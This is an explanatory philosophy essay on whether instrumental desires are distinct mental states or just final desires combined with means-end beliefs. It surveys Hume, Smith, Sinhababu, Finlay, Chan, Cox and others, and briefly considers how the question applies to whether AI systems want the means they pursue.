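# Are instrumental desires separate mental states, or final desires combined with beliefs about means?

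## Wanting something as a means to something else

People want some things for their own sake and others for what those things lead to. Someone who wants to exercise usually wants to for the sake of health, and most people who want money want it for what it will buy. Philosophers call this kind of want an instrumental desire, but they disagree about what it is, and some deny that it is really a desire at all. The desire to exercise may be a separate mental state, produced by the desire for health and a belief that exercise promotes it, or it may be only those two states, suitably combined. This is a question in the philosophy of mind, but experiments on animals and people bear on it, and it also arises when people ask whether an AI system wants the things it pursues.

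The standard illustration comes from David Hume's *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his eighteenth-century book on the principles of morals. Hume imagined asking a man why he exercises. The man answers that he wants to keep his health. Asked why he wants health, he says that sickness is painful. Asked why he hates pain, he can give no further reason. Hume added that the man might have answered the second question differently, by saying that he needs health for his work, works to get money, and wants money because it buys pleasure. He could give no further reason for wanting pleasure either. Hume thought that we cannot want each thing only for the sake of another, without end, so something must be desirable "on its own account".

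### Ends, means and the belief that joins them

A final desire is a desire for something at least partly for its own sake, such as the desire to be free of pain that the man in the example has. (Other authors call such desires "intrinsic", "ultimate" or "non-instrumental".) A means-end belief is the belief that one thing would bring about another or make it more likely, such as the belief that exercise keeps people healthy. The base of an instrumental desire is the final desire and means-end belief that explain it. In a long chain, the base is several steps removed from the instrumental desire. The man exercises for his health, but he wants health as a means too, so his desire to exercise ultimately rests on his aversion to pain and his beliefs about exercise, sickness and pain.

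Some writers define an instrumental desire as one that consists at least partly of the desire and belief behind it, which settles the question by definition. Cox (2022), in *Constitutivism about Instrumental Desire and Introspective Belief*, prefers a neutral definition that is already common in the literature, on which an instrumental desire is one that another desire and a means-end belief rationally explain. A rational explanation shows what the person saw in favor of the thing desired. A man's wish for health and his belief that exercise will improve it explain his desire to go running in this way. A knock on the head might also explain the desire, but it would not show what he saw in favor of running. The definition leaves open whether the wish and the belief cause the desire or are what it consists of.

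Some wants serve another want without being instrumental in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes someone woken by a drunken reveller, who wants to yell at him but also wants not to act on that urge. If she holds back so that nobody throws rocks at her window, silence is a means to keeping the window intact. But if she holds back because she wants to be civil, her silence is an instance of civility, and her wanting to stay silent involves no belief about what silence would cause.

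A person can also want something both for its own sake and as a means. A father who wants his child to do well for the child's sake may also want it because he would lose sleep if the child did badly. His desire counts as final because it is at least partly for the child's sake, and he would still have it if worry no longer kept him awake. So the argument is mostly about merely instrumental desires, where the person wants something only for what it leads to.

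### Wanting, wanting most, and intending

Philosophers use "desire" more broadly than most people do. The word covers cravings, faint wishes such as wanting to turn the heating up, and wants that are outweighed by other wants. A person can want to go out for a beer and also want to stay in because it is raining. Each desire has some weight, and her overall preference is a separate matter. A common way to compare weights is to ask which desire she would act on if she believed that she could satisfy either but not both, and all else were equal. An instrumental desire needs only some weight, so someone who wants a beer and knows that the pub sells it can have an instrumental desire to go there even if she prefers, overall, to stay dry.

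Philosophers call a desire occurrent while it plays some part in what a person thinks, feels or does, and standing while it does not. Someone may want a new pair of skates for two or three months before buying them, and for most of that time the desire is a standing one. People may not act on an occurrent desire, as when a man longs for his bed the whole time he is making breakfast. Some philosophers accept only occurrent desires as real and regard standing desires as mere dispositions to produce them. But standing desires seem to explain things. For example, a woman notices a new tin of tea on a kitchen counter because she has a standing desire to know what teas are on offer. The dispute about instrumental desires is sharpest over standing ones, because it concerns what remains in a person's mind between working out a means and acting on it.

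Intentions differ from desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) discusses the planning theory of Michael Bratman, who calls intentions "conduct-controlling pro-attitudes". A pro-attitude is any state of favouring something. On Monday, a person may want to go to the pub on Friday evening more than she wants to do anything else that evening, but still not have decided to go. Once she intends to go, she tends to stop reconsidering and starts to plan the details, such as who else is coming and how to get home. Intentions also have to meet stricter standards than desires do. Bratman thinks it is irrational to intend two things that cannot both happen, although there is nothing wrong with wanting both.

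Still, intentions and desires are closely related. Most philosophers of action accept that a person who intends to do something must want to do it, at least in a thin sense of "want". Someone who reluctantly keeps a promise may deny wanting to because she has no appetite for it, but she still has the will to do it. Some philosophers go further and try to analyze intentions entirely in terms of desires and means-end beliefs. However, a person can also want things that she cannot plan to do, such as dry weather tomorrow as a means to a good picnic.

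### Causes, constituents and roles

A switch causes a light to be on. The two are separate things connected by a wire, so a wiring fault could leave the light on with the switch off. Bricks constitute a wall when they are suitably arranged, though not when they are in a heap. The wall is not a second thing connected to the bricks, so no fault could leave it standing after the bricks have gone.

The separate-state view holds that an instrumental desire is a mental state distinct from the final desire and means-end belief that normally cause it. According to the reductive view, it consists only of that desire and belief, suitably related. Michael Smith, the reductive view's best-known defender, describes the two as "standing in a suitable relation". He needs some such condition because a tired or distracted person can want a beer and believe that the pub on the corner sells it without ever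 putting the two together.

Even if instrumental desires come and go with the final desires and beliefs about means behind them, this doesn't show whether they are made up of those states, as a wall is made up of bricks, or caused by them. Cox, who favours the reductive view, uses the example of a light and its switch against a quick argument of Smith's to show that an effect can depend on its cause for as long as it lasts. Any argument from dependence therefore has to show that constitution explains the dependence better than causation does.

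Both sides can state their disagreement more exactly by distinguishing a mental state's role from its realizer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines functionalism as the doctrine that the type of a mental state depends on the role it plays in a system, not on what it is made of. The realizer is whatever plays that role in a particular creature. Pain might have one realizer in the human nervous system and another in a Martian or an android, and on the functionalist theory all three creatures could be in pain. Both sides can agree that something in a person who exercises for health plays the role of wanting to exercise. They disagree about whether the realizer is a separate state or the person's desire for health combined with the belief that exercise promotes it.

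The role of an instrumental desire could be filled by a separate state or by a final desire and a belief about means together, just as a small club may have a treasurer or let the chair and the secretary look after the money between them. Either way, somebody does the treasurer's job, and an outsider who saw only the accounts might never learn which arrangement the club had. Cox therefore considers the question empirical. A sufficiently advanced cognitive science could in principle show which states play which roles, though Cox thinks the field is far from doing so and may never offer more than indirect evidence.

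### What a desire is in the first place

Whether instrumental desires could be separate states depends partly on what a desire is, and four theories of desire matter most for this dispute. According to the most widely held, to want something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. Timothy Schroeder, drawing on neuroscience, identifies wanting something with using representations of it to drive reward-based learning, which is unconscious. For functionalists such as David Lewis, a desire is an internal state that plays enough of the causal roles people associate with desire, including roles in action, pleasure and attention. Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson hold that a desire is a state of the whole creature, which the creature has if its behaviour makes it legitimate to interpret it as having that desire.

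These theories favor some answers over others. If wanting is only a disposition to act, then a person who wants a beer and believes that going to the pub would get her one already seems to have the disposition to go, and it is hard to see what a further state would add. On the learning theory, it is an open question whether thoughts of the pub drive any learning of their own, and they may not.

Philosophers who think of the mind as a network of causes usually say that reasoning, conscious or not, automatically generates a new desire for the means in a rational person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, interpretationists are likely to say instead that we should credit someone with wanting the means once we credit her with wanting the end and believing that the means would make it more likely, whether or not anything further has happened in her mind.

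### The dispute over one trip to the pub

Thomas Nagel found it puzzling that thirst, which we would expect to move a person to drink, can also move her to put a coin in a vending machine. Her knowledge of how the machine works is part of the explanation, but he wanted to know how that knowledge combines with her thirst to produce the action. Finlay (2008), in *Motivation to the Means*, lists some obvious answers. Given her belief about the machine, the desire for the drink might directly move her to insert the coin. It might instead produce a separate desire to insert the coin, which then moves her. Or she might already have had a general desire to take the means to her ends, whatever they are. This last answer seems to postpone the puzzle without solving it, because the general desire would still have to combine with a belief about coins to move her, and how they combine is what needs explaining.

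Suppose Rosa wants a beer, believes that she can get one at the pub, and so wants to go to the pub. On the separate-state view, her desire for beer and her belief have caused a new state, a desire to go to the pub. On the reductive view, she does want to go, but this desire is just the combination of her desire for beer and her belief. On a more austere view, she has no desire to go to the pub. She desires beer and believes she can get it there, and "she wants to go to the pub" is a convenient way of reporting both. Some philosophers instead replace the desire for the means with an intention, so that Rosa wants the beer and intends to go to the pub.

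In ordinary cases, these positions all predict that Rosa will put on her coat and go. Their predictions can differ when something changes, such as when she learns that the pub has stopped serving beer. If her desire to go is a separate mental state, it could persist for a while after she has lost her reason for it, without becoming a final desire. If it was only her desire for beer combined with her belief that she could get it there, it ends when she loses that belief.

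The two views also differ over how to count the strength of a person's motivation. If a woman wants a beer and believes she can get one at the pub, her desire for beer already motivates her to go there. If her desire to go is a separate state with its own motivating force, defenders of that view have to explain why she isn't twice as eager to go as the desire for beer alone would make her. On the reductive view, the only motivating force is that of her desire for beer.

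The two views differ on what an observer has to find in an AI system to say that it wants a means. Such a system may choose effective means because training reinforced those choices, without ever working them out from an end. On the reductive view, wanting the means consists in having the end and believing that the means serves it, whether these are states inside the system or part of the best interpretation of its behaviour. On the separate-state view, the system might contain a distinct state that functions as a desire for the means. A researcher could look for that state directly, but it would be an instrumental desire only if it were linked to some end.

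## Versions of the reductive view

Nagel assumed that thirst can move a person to drink. He counted drinking among the "immediate, spontaneous manifestations" of thirst, but putting a coin in a vending machine did not seem to him to be one. Every version of the reductive view has to explain how a desire for one thing leads someone to do another, and the versions differ mostly in that explanation.

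Nagel and Christine Korsgaard, who asked the same question, wanted more than a description of how human minds happen to work. Korsgaard pointed out that we can imagine a being who works out how to get what it wants and then feels no inclination to act, or even one drawn to actions it expects to make matters worse. If we differ from these beings only by luck, it is hard to see why inserting the coin should be rational. Both philosophers concluded that reason has to supply the missing motivation. Finlay set out to show that the desire for the drink is enough.

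### A general desire to take the means

Finlay lists three answers to Nagel, one of which is that people have a general desire to take the means to their ends. Natural selection could well have favored such a desire, but using it to explain why people take the means leads to a regress. Suppose that Rosa's thirst and her belief that inserting a coin will release a drink cannot move her without the general desire. She then also has to believe that inserting the coin would satisfy the general desire. But this desire and belief are the same kind of pair that supposedly could not move her. If such pairs always need a further desire, Rosa needs one to do whatever satisfies the general desire, and then another after that. If the general desire and the belief about how to satisfy it can move her without a further desire, then her thirst and her belief about the coin could have done so too.

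A defender might reply that the two pairs differ, because inserting the coin causes Rosa to get a drink but is itself a case of taking the means to her ends. Donald Davidson thought that cases like this needed no further explanation. When a man who wants to turn on the light flips the switch, flipping the switch and turning on the light are one action under two descriptions. Still, Rosa has to believe that inserting the coin is a case of what she wants. Finlay argues that even drinking depends on belief in this way, since a person has to believe that there is liquid in her mouth before she can want to swallow it. If desires can combine with beliefs like that without a special desire, there is little reason to think that beliefs about causes need one.

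Either Rosa has a separate desire for the means, or her thirst and her belief together move her to act without one.

### Smith's complex state

Michael Smith defends the reductive view in his half of the symposium *Instrumental desires, instrumental rationality* (Smith and Harcourt 2004). He accepts that Rosa, who wants beer and believes the pub sells it, also wants to go to the pub. But he holds that her desire to go is a complex state made up of that desire and belief, and is "nothing over and above" the two in a suitable relation. Together they move her to go. Smith reached this view partly because desires for means seem to vanish as soon as their grounds do.

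In *Constitutivism about Instrumental Desire and Introspective Belief*, Cox distinguishes Smith's claim that an instrumental desire consists wholly of the desire and belief behind it from the weaker claim that it consists at least partly of them. On the weaker claim, Rosa's instrumental desire must include her desire for beer and her belief about the pub, but it may also include something else.

Smith's phrase "suitable relation" could mean either that conditions are right for Rosa to put her desire and her belief together, or that she has actually done so. On the second reading, something happens in her mind when she comes to want to go to the pub. This need not be a problem for Smith's view, because something can happen without a new state coming into existence, just as pushing two chairs together makes a pair without making a third chair.

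Neil Sinhababu suggests that attention brings a desire and a belief together. *Précis of Humean Nature* (Sinhababu 2018) points out that knowing that a certain bus goes to the station will not get a traveler onto it unless he thinks of this in time. Usually he will, because wanting something draws a person's attention to whatever he associates with it. In the same way, Rosa's desire for a beer makes her think of places that sell beer, and so of the pub.

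King (2018), in *The Mechanics and Psychology of Practical Reasoning*, finds this account incomplete. Saying that magnets snap together when they get close enough doesn't explain why magnets do this and eggs don't. Similarly, attention may bring a desire and a belief close together, but that doesn't explain why they then move the person to act. King presents this as a gap in the theory, not a refutation. I think that is fair, but the gap is important for anyone who says that wanting the means is just having two suitably related states.

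Finlay describes Smith differently, as thinking that a desire for the means moves us and that practical reason, not the desire for the end, generates that desire. This sounds like the separate-state view, but the two descriptions are compatible if reason generates the desire for the means by bringing together the desire for the end and the belief about the means. Reason would then generate Rosa's desire to go to the pub without adding a state to the two she already had.

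### Mere manifestations, and desires that don't count

In *In Praise of Desire*, Arpaly and Schroeder regard final desires as a natural kind, a category that exists in nature, as gold does. On their view, these desires are brain states that commonly cause impulses to act, produce feelings, and affect attention and learning. Instrumental desires are "mere manifestations" of final desires and beliefs. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they hold that to act for a reason is to act on an intrinsic (final) desire. So if Rosa wants beer for its own sake, she acts on that desire when she sets off for the pub, and "she wants to go to the pub" describes the form that desire takes given her beliefs.

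The word "manifestation" is somewhat ambiguous. A rash is a manifestation of measles, but it is distinct from the measles that causes it, and a doctor can treat it separately. If Rosa's wanting to go to the pub were like the rash, Arpaly and Schroeder would hold a version of the separate-state view. They seem to rule this out when they add that instrumental desires don't appear to have interesting lives of their own.

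Sinhababu goes further in his book *Humean Nature*, where he says that the combinations people call instrumental desires shouldn't count as desires. Rosa's desire for beer moves her once it is combined with her belief about the pub. In *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, Sinhababu (2009) had already described motivation as increasing with the strength of a person's desire and with how likely she thinks an action is to satisfy it. A desire for the means plays no part in this account. "She wants to go to the pub" would then be a convenient way to convey what Rosa wants and believes.

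His other writings are harder to fit with this. In *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, Sinhababu (2013) said that a person instrumentally desires each step between her action and her goal, though he suggested that these desires may have no force beyond that of the final desire. The 2018 précis also includes a principle that reasoning creates a desire for the means by combining a desire for an end with a belief about how to promote it.

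King takes that principle literally. She describes three ways in which a desire and a belief might combine. They might fit together like puzzle pieces, produce a third state as parents produce a child, or form a new state and disappear, like the ingredients of a cake. She thinks Sinhababu means the second. But if the combination is not a further desire, the first seems to fit his view better. Perhaps "creating a desire for the means" is his shorthand for combining the two states. The principle would still serve a purpose on this reading, because he uses it mainly to deny that beliefs can produce new desires through reasoning without an existing desire.

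### Chan's appeal to intention

David Chan also denies that Rosa has a desire to go to the pub. He argues that such an instrumental desire, which he calls an "extrinsic desire", would have no motivating role of its own, that we don't need it to fill any other role, and that reason does not generate it. On his view, Rosa has a desire for beer, a belief about the pub and an intention to go there. The intention, rather than an instrumental desire, gets her to go. When her friends say that she wants to go to the pub, they are calling this intention a desire.

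Defenders of the reductive view therefore cannot easily rely on Chan. If an intention is a state in its own right, as Michael Bratman holds, then Rosa gains a new mental state when she settles on the pub. Chan and defenders of the separate-state view would then disagree only about what kind of state it is.

But if an intention is a kind of desire, as in Sinhababu's 2013 account, Chan's proposal reintroduces the desires it was meant to eliminate. On Sinhababu's account, a person who intends something wants it, either finally or instrumentally, and believes that she will be in a situation where some action of hers would make it more likely. She is also ready to act, without further reasoning, once she thinks the situation has arrived. An intention to go to the pub would then just be a desire to go to the pub, accompanied by this kind of belief and readiness to act.

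### Finlay on what wanting involves

Finlay's own answer to Nagel is that wanting an end already includes being moved toward what one believes to be the means to it. He starts from a theory of desire that he thinks Nagel and Korsgaard accept, on which wanting something essentially involves some motivation toward it. This can't just be motivation to do the thing wanted, because many of the things people want are not actions. A mother may want her children to be happy, but their being happy is not something she can do. Nor is her desire really a desire to make them happy, since she might be just as satisfied if they became happy without her help. Finlay argues that the only thing left for her to be motivated toward is making it so that they are happy.

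To believe that something is a means to an end is to believe that doing it would bring about the end or help to. Someone motivated toward the end is therefore already motivated toward what she believes is a means to it, and she needs neither reason nor a further desire to motivate her.

Someone might still object that a person can be motivated to drink without being motivated to insert a coin. Finlay replies that this depends on how we describe the action. A woman at a vending machine, if asked what she is doing, will probably say that she is getting a drink. She is also pushing small metal disks through a slot, but she isn't motivated to do it under that description.

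This motivation need not lead to any visible action. Finlay imagines Jason, who is in love with his brother's wife and keeps it secret all his life. When a job abroad comes up, Jason briefly counts the distance from her as a reason to refuse it, then recoils from the thought. Finlay regards that brief weighing as a mental activity that protects what Jason wants. He thinks an active desire consists of such activities, which also include looking for means, making plans and forming intentions.

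Rosa, then, has a desire for beer and a belief about how to get it. The belief directs the desire, and the desire moves her to go to the pub without any desire for the means. "She wants to go to the pub" is a loose way of saying that her desire for beer is moving her to go there.

Finlay's argument depends on the theory of desire he starts from, as he acknowledges. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schroeder's learning theory implies that a creature could want sunny days without being able to move or feel anything. If that is possible, being moved toward the means is a common effect of wanting something rather than part of wanting itself, and Nagel's question is open again.

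### Reducing a desire and denying it

Smith thinks, roughly, that Rosa's desire to go to the pub exists but is nothing over and above her final desire and her belief about means, much as a wall is nothing over and above its bricks. Sinhababu, in his book, and Chan and Finlay think that Rosa doesn't really have a desire to go to the pub, but that someone who says she does is telling us something true about her final desire and belief. They treat this as something like saying that the sun rose at six, which tells us something true about the rotation of the earth although the sun doesn't really rise.

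The difference matters when philosophers appeal to what people say they want. In *How Verbal Reports of Desire May Mislead*, Gregory sets aside as implausible Chan's denial that people have instrumental desires, because it seems true that many people want to win the lottery. He argues that they can't want this for its own sake, because they would stop wanting it if their beliefs changed in the right way.

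This is a reasonable objection to someone who denies that there are such desires, but not to Smith, who can agree that the report is true. Nor does the truth of the report show that it describes a separate state. *On Giving Yourself a Sign* (Dealy 2024) gives an example. Dealy wants a new car. He thinks it is also true that he wants to have a new car and an even number of hairs on his head, because he believes that having both would be a means to having the car, or a sign of it. But he never daydreams about the combination, and he wouldn't be at all disappointed to get the car and find that he had an odd number of hairs. Dealy calls a desire like this idle, and contrasts it with working desires, which have the usual effects on a person's thoughts, feelings and actions. We can say that he has the idle desire without supposing that any state in his mind has the effects that a working desire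 for the combination would have.

People often deny wanting the means they take, but this is also weak evidence and gives Chan little support. Someone who says "I don't want to go to the dentist" probably means that she wants not to go, rather than that she has no desire to go. That is compatible with wanting to go for the sake of her teeth. Gregory adds that people tend not to mention weak or obvious desires, and sometimes even deny having them. A man may say that he doesn't want to go to work when he only means that he doesn't enjoy it. If pressed, he would admit that he wants to go to pay the rent.

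Another approach is to ask whether the combination of Rosa's desire and belief acts like a desire. Sinhababu (2009) holds that desires not only motivate action but also cause pleasure at good news, direct attention and grow stronger when a person vividly imagines what she wants. Rosa will be pleased to hear that the pub is open, she will notice its sign from across the street, and picturing the bar will make her keener to go. By these standards she does seem to want to go to the pub. But her desire for beer would also explain all of this, since an open pub improves her chances of getting one and she associates the pub with beer. I suspect that Smith and Sinhababu disagree largely about how to use the word "desire", since they can agree about what is in Rosa's mind and what makes her go to the pub.

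### Means outside a person's control

Chan's view has more trouble with means that a person can do nothing about. Suppose a dentist has tied a woman to his chair and is about to pull out a healthy tooth. She wants him to leave her alone because that would spare her the pain, but she can't intend that he do so, since it isn't up to her. Being left alone might count as part of being spared the pain, but she could also want a power cut, not for its own sake but because it would stop the drill. This looks like an ordinary desire for a means, and there is no intention to replace it with.

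Chan could say that she wishes for a power cut but doesn't desire one. Some philosophers who tie desire closely to action say something similar about a person who wants a committee to decide in her favor regardless of what she does. But a wish she has only because of what a power cut would do for her still seems to be an instrumental desire.

His better option is to say that she wants to be spared the pain, believes that a power cut would spare her, and has no further attitude toward the power cut. This would fit his claim that we don't need extrinsic desires for purposes other than motivation. But he would then be explaining her case with only a final desire and a belief, and no intention. If those are enough for the woman in the chair, it is unclear why they aren't enough for Rosa.

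Smith's view easily accounts for the case. He thinks that instrumental rationality consists in coherence between final desires and means-end beliefs, and he notes that only some means-end beliefs are about things a person could do. The belief about the power cut is one that isn't. Finlay can also account for the case, because he thinks that even someone who knows she is helpless may keep looking for a way out. Her desire to escape might make her listen for any flicker in the sound of the drill.

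### Wanting a sign

Some desires depend on other desires without involving a belief about means. Dealy describes Tom, who has texted Judy to ask whether she likes him. Tom wants her to answer "yes" because that would be a sign that she already likes him, not because he thinks the answer would make her like him. Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley call such desires signatory.

Dealy argues that Tom's hope for a "yes" among his messages is more than a desire to know how Judy feels, because Tom might keep hoping even after learning that hackers have scrambled the messages so thoroughly that nobody will ever read them. Dealy's second example is Damon, who is dying and would like Atlantis to have existed. Damon has given up hope of ever finding out, but he still hopes that there are Atlantean artifacts on the ocean floor.

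Damon's hope about the artifacts may just be his hope about Atlantis, together with his belief that artifacts would be evidence for it. This applies the reductive view to signs, and it suggests that defenders of the view should not insist on a means-end belief. They should say that wanting one thing for the sake of another consists of a desire for the second and a belief that the first would either cause it or be evidence for it. They could then explain why a "yes" would delight Tom, since it would make him more confident of something he wants to be true. It would be odd to explain desires for means in this way and then say that desires for signs are separate states.

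The case is harder when a person can produce the sign himself. Dealy's example is Donny, who believes that an extremely reliable predictor mailed him a million dollars if, and only if, she predicted that he would bowl a strike tonight. Donny knows that a strike won't cause the money to arrive, because she has either mailed it or not. He expects no pleasure from bowling a strike, but he wants to bowl one because it would be a sign that he is about to be rich, and he can try to get one by going bowling. Dealy argues that this gives him a reason to go, at least from his own point of view, and that it would be irrational for him to stay home without a reason.

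If Donny goes bowling, it is not clear that his desire for money can explain this in the way Rosa's desire for beer explains her trip to the pub. On Finlay's account, wanting the money involves being motivated toward whatever he thinks would help bring it about, and he doesn't think bowling would. Sinhababu's 2009 account has the same difficulty, because it also refers to what a person believes he can bring about. In his 2018 version, people are motivated to do what they believe will raise the probability of what they want. That could cover Donny, but only if producing evidence for something without affecting it counts as raising its probability.

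The separate-state view has a simple explanation. Donny's desire for money and his belief about the predictor have produced a desire to bowl a strike, and that desire moves him to go bowling in the usual way. Defenders of the reductive view can say either that someone who saw his situation clearly would stay at home, or that a desire and a belief about evidence can move a person to act without any further desire. If they choose the second answer, they have to accept that wanting something can move people to do things they know will not help them get it.

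## Whether a rational agent who wants the end must want the means

The best-known argument for the reductive view starts from the idea that a rational person has little choice about wanting the means to her ends. If a woman wants to keep her health and believes that exercise would help, it seems that she can't be fully rational and have no desire to exercise. The reductive view has a simple explanation for this, which is that her desire to exercise is just her desire to keep her health combined with her belief that exercise would help.

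Cox calls this the argument from necessitation. *Constitutivism about Instrumental Desire and Introspective Belief* sets out the argument step by step and then rejects it. Cox still accepts the reductive view, but for a different reason, concerning how desires for means come and go.

### The argument from necessitation

In Cox's example, Jane wants to stay healthy and believes that exercising is a means to that. The first premise is that if Jane has this desire and this belief, and is fully rational, then necessarily she wants to exercise. Her desire to exercise may be weak, and she may still prefer to stay on the sofa. The premise includes the rationality condition because a muddled or distracted Jane could have the desire and the belief without wanting to exercise.

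According to the second premise, the best explanation of this necessity is that Jane's desire to exercise consists wholly of her desire for health, her belief about exercise and her being fully rational. The argument doesn't depend on who Jane is or what she wants, so if it works for her, it works for instrumental desires in general.

Most of the difficulty lies in the second premise, because showing that two things necessarily go together doesn't explain why they do. Bricks in a certain arrangement must form a wall, because a wall is nothing more than bricks so arranged. Every bachelor must be unmarried, but here the dependence runs the other way, since being unmarried is part of being a bachelor. Two things might also go together because one consists of a third thing that is part of the other.

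Cox considers all three kinds of explanation for Jane. One requires a third thing, but nobody has suggested what that could be. Another, like the explanation about bachelors, would make wanting to exercise part of wanting health, believing that exercise promotes it, and being rational. That seems wrong at first, because neither her desire for health nor her belief seems to contain a desire to exercise. The remaining explanation is the reductive view, which treats her desire to exercise like the wall.

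### What "fully rational" means

Cox's objection concerns the part about being rational. He credits its essentials to Amy Kind, who raised it in 2003 against an argument by Sydney Shoemaker about self-knowledge. Shoemaker held, roughly, that a rational person who believes that it is about to rain, and who can understand the question whether she believes this, will also believe that she believes it. He concluded that her second belief is just the first belief together with her rationality, intelligence and grasp of the relevant concepts. Philosophers who study introspection have mostly accepted Kind's objection. Cox thinks that philosophers who write about desire have not noticed that it applies to their work too.

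Suppose that being fully rational means conforming to all the rules of rationality, and that one of the rules is to want the means to one's ends. If Jane wants health and believes that exercise promotes it, she conforms only if she wants to exercise. Wanting to exercise is therefore part of her conformity, so her conformity can't be part of her wanting to exercise. Cox compares this to paying taxes. If the law requires people to pay by the end of the year, someone who has fully complied with the law must have paid. But paying is part of complying, and nobody would say that a person's payment consists partly of her compliance.

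On this meaning of "fully rational", the first premise is true, but the explanation that fits it is the one about bachelors. The premise also doesn't favor the reductive view, because a defender of the separate-state view can agree that a fully rational Jane must want to exercise, and add that without this desire she would lack a further state that rationality requires.

Alternatively, being fully rational could mean having a disposition to conform to the rules, with nothing to stop it from operating. Shoemaker seems to have had this in mind, since he compared a person's rationality to the dryness of the powder in a bomb. Jane can have the disposition before she wants to exercise, so it is not circular to make it part of what her wanting to exercise consists of. But on this reading the first premise seems false. Dry powder explodes when someone lights it because of the laws of nature, and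 those laws could have been different. Similarly, Jane's disposition might guarantee, given the laws of psychology, that she will come to want to exercise, but Cox denies that it makes this necessary in the stronger sense the argument needs. We would also expect a lawlike connection if her desire for health and her belief caused a separate desire.

Some philosophers think that the laws of nature could not have been different. If they are right, the first premise may be true after all. But then every cause would necessitate its effect in the right conditions, and a necessary connection would no longer be a reason to think that one thing consists of another.

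One could also add, as part of the premise, that Jane's disposition actually operates. But part of its operating is her coming to want to exercise, so the problem about taxes arises again. Cox concludes that the argument seems convincing only because readers confuse the two meanings of "fully rational".

### Smith's suitable relation

Smith's statement of the reductive view refers to a suitable relation instead of full rationality, but Cox suspects that the same problem remains. If Jane's desire for health and her belief about exercise are suitably related as soon as they trigger her disposition to want the means, they could be suitably related without her wanting to exercise, because a disposition can be triggered without operating. If they are suitably related only once the disposition has operated, then being suitably related already includes her wanting to exercise, which is what Smith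 set out to explain.

Smith's later work suggests a solution. Following Carl Hempel, Smith argues in *Beyond Belief and Desire* (2011) that explaining an action takes more than a desire and a belief. His example is John, who wants above all else to get muscly and is certain that exercising would achieve this. If John is instrumentally irrational, he will form no desire to exercise, and he won't exercise. He needs both to have the capacity to put his desires and beliefs together and to use it on this occasion. In *A constitutivist theory of reasons* (2013), Smith adds that a final desire and a belief constitute an instrumental desire when they combine under the influence of this capacity.

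This answers Cox only if Smith can describe the combination without mentioning the desire for the means, which it is supposed to explain. We can describe how bricks must be arranged to make a wall by giving their positions, without using the word "wall". Smith describes the capacity that combines the desire for the end with the belief about the means, but he says much less about how the two are arranged. If exercising the capacity is simply coming to want the means, his account is circular. If it is some other process that joins the desire for the end and the belief, the account is not circular, but he still has to say what joins them.

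One of Smith's examples suggests that someone can want an end without wanting every means he believes would achieve it. Suppose John believes that he could get muscly either by exercising a lot or by exercising less and taking pills. The pills would be quicker, but he doesn't mind how long it takes, and he is equally confident in both methods. He takes the pills. If he is fully instrumentally rational, according to Smith, he also has an equally strong desire to exercise without taking pills, and would have done so if there had been no pills. But he may instead be someone who tends not to form desires for means when the reward is a long way off. In that case, he might well have done nothing without the pills. Smith thinks that which explanation is correct is an empirical question about what caused John to act.

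So two men could have the same final desire and the same beliefs, and do the same thing, while only the first has a desire just to exercise. A defender of the separate-state view would say that the first man has an extra state. Smith has to say that the first man's desire for muscles and belief about exercise are joined, unlike the other man's, and stay joined while he is busy with the pills. The reductive view is therefore less economical than it first appears, because it needs a lasting connection as well as the two states, even if that connection isn't a further desire. It is also possible that the rational man has no desire just to exercise while the pills are available, and would form one only if he learned that they had run out.

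Defenders of the reductive view could try to describe the connection by its effects. Perhaps Jane's desire and belief are suitably related when, together, they make her ready to exercise if she gets the chance. This description doesn't mention wanting to exercise, but if a desire is a disposition to act, it describes everything that wanting to exercise involves. However, to cover the woman in the dentist's chair who wants a power cut, it would have to include other effects, such as being pleased when the lights flicker. It would also rely on a theory of desire, and the argument from necessitation was attractive partly because it seemed not to need one.

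Cox's dilemma therefore removes an argument for the reductive view but does not refute the view. Smith could still be right that Jane's desire to exercise is a complex state, even if the necessity gives us no reason to believe it.

Wallace (2001) agrees that desire and belief are not enough, but he thinks the missing element is a capacity for active self-determination, by which rational agents choose what to do. He argues that we can't account for instrumental rationality without it. Smith thinks we don't need a faculty of choice just before action, because he thinks we can explain who is at fault for a failure by asking whether the person lacked the relevant rational capacities or had them and didn't use them. If Wallace is right, someone who wants an end but does nothing about it may have failed to make a decision, and this tells us little about whether her desire for the means would have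 been a separate state.

### Ways of failing to want the means

People can fail to want the means to their ends for several reasons, and some of these failures bear on the dispute more than others. Suppose a bookseller wants to sell more travel guides. He knows that most of his customers come in by the side door and that people tend to buy what they see first. But he is tired and never connects the two facts, so it doesn't occur to him to want the guides moved to the side door.

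The bookseller may not yet believe that moving the guides would increase sales, even though he believes two things from which he could work it out. If so, he lacks part of the base, so this is not a case of having the base without the instrumental desire. Both views then predict that he will have no desire to move the guides.

Suppose instead that he did work it out last month and would say so if asked. Today he is rearranging the shop and thinking only about keeping the fire exits clear. He has the final desire and the means-end belief, but he still seems to have no desire to move the guides. This case doesn't favor either view, because Smith's condition about a suitable relation already allows for it, and the separate-state view can say that the final desire and the belief haven't yet caused a desire to move the guides.

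Smith (1988), in *Reason and Desire*, describes another kind of failure. A man wants to buy a Picasso and believes that the painting in front of him is a Picasso, but he has no desire to buy it. Hume thought that we can criticize a desire as unreasonable only by criticizing the beliefs behind it. But this man's beliefs may all be true, and he may be good at drawing conclusions from them. Smith concludes that the man violates a separate rule about desires, which Smith compares to the rule that someone who believes one thing, and believes that it implies another, ought to believe the other too.

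The comparison with belief fits the separate-state view better than the view Smith defended later. A person who draws a conclusion from two beliefs normally ends up with a third belief, and in 1988 Smith wrote of forming new desires from old desires and beliefs. He could keep the rule on his 2004 view, but the man in the gallery would then be failing to combine the states he already has, and the comparison would be looser.

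The most important case for the dispute is Korsgaard's example of someone who works out how to get what she wants but feels no inclination to act. She isn't distracted, and she has thought about the means and the end together. If she really has no desire for the means, then thinking of the two together isn't enough to turn a desire and a belief into an instrumental desire. The missing step could be the formation of a new state, or whatever Smith means by exercising the capacity to be instrumentally rational.

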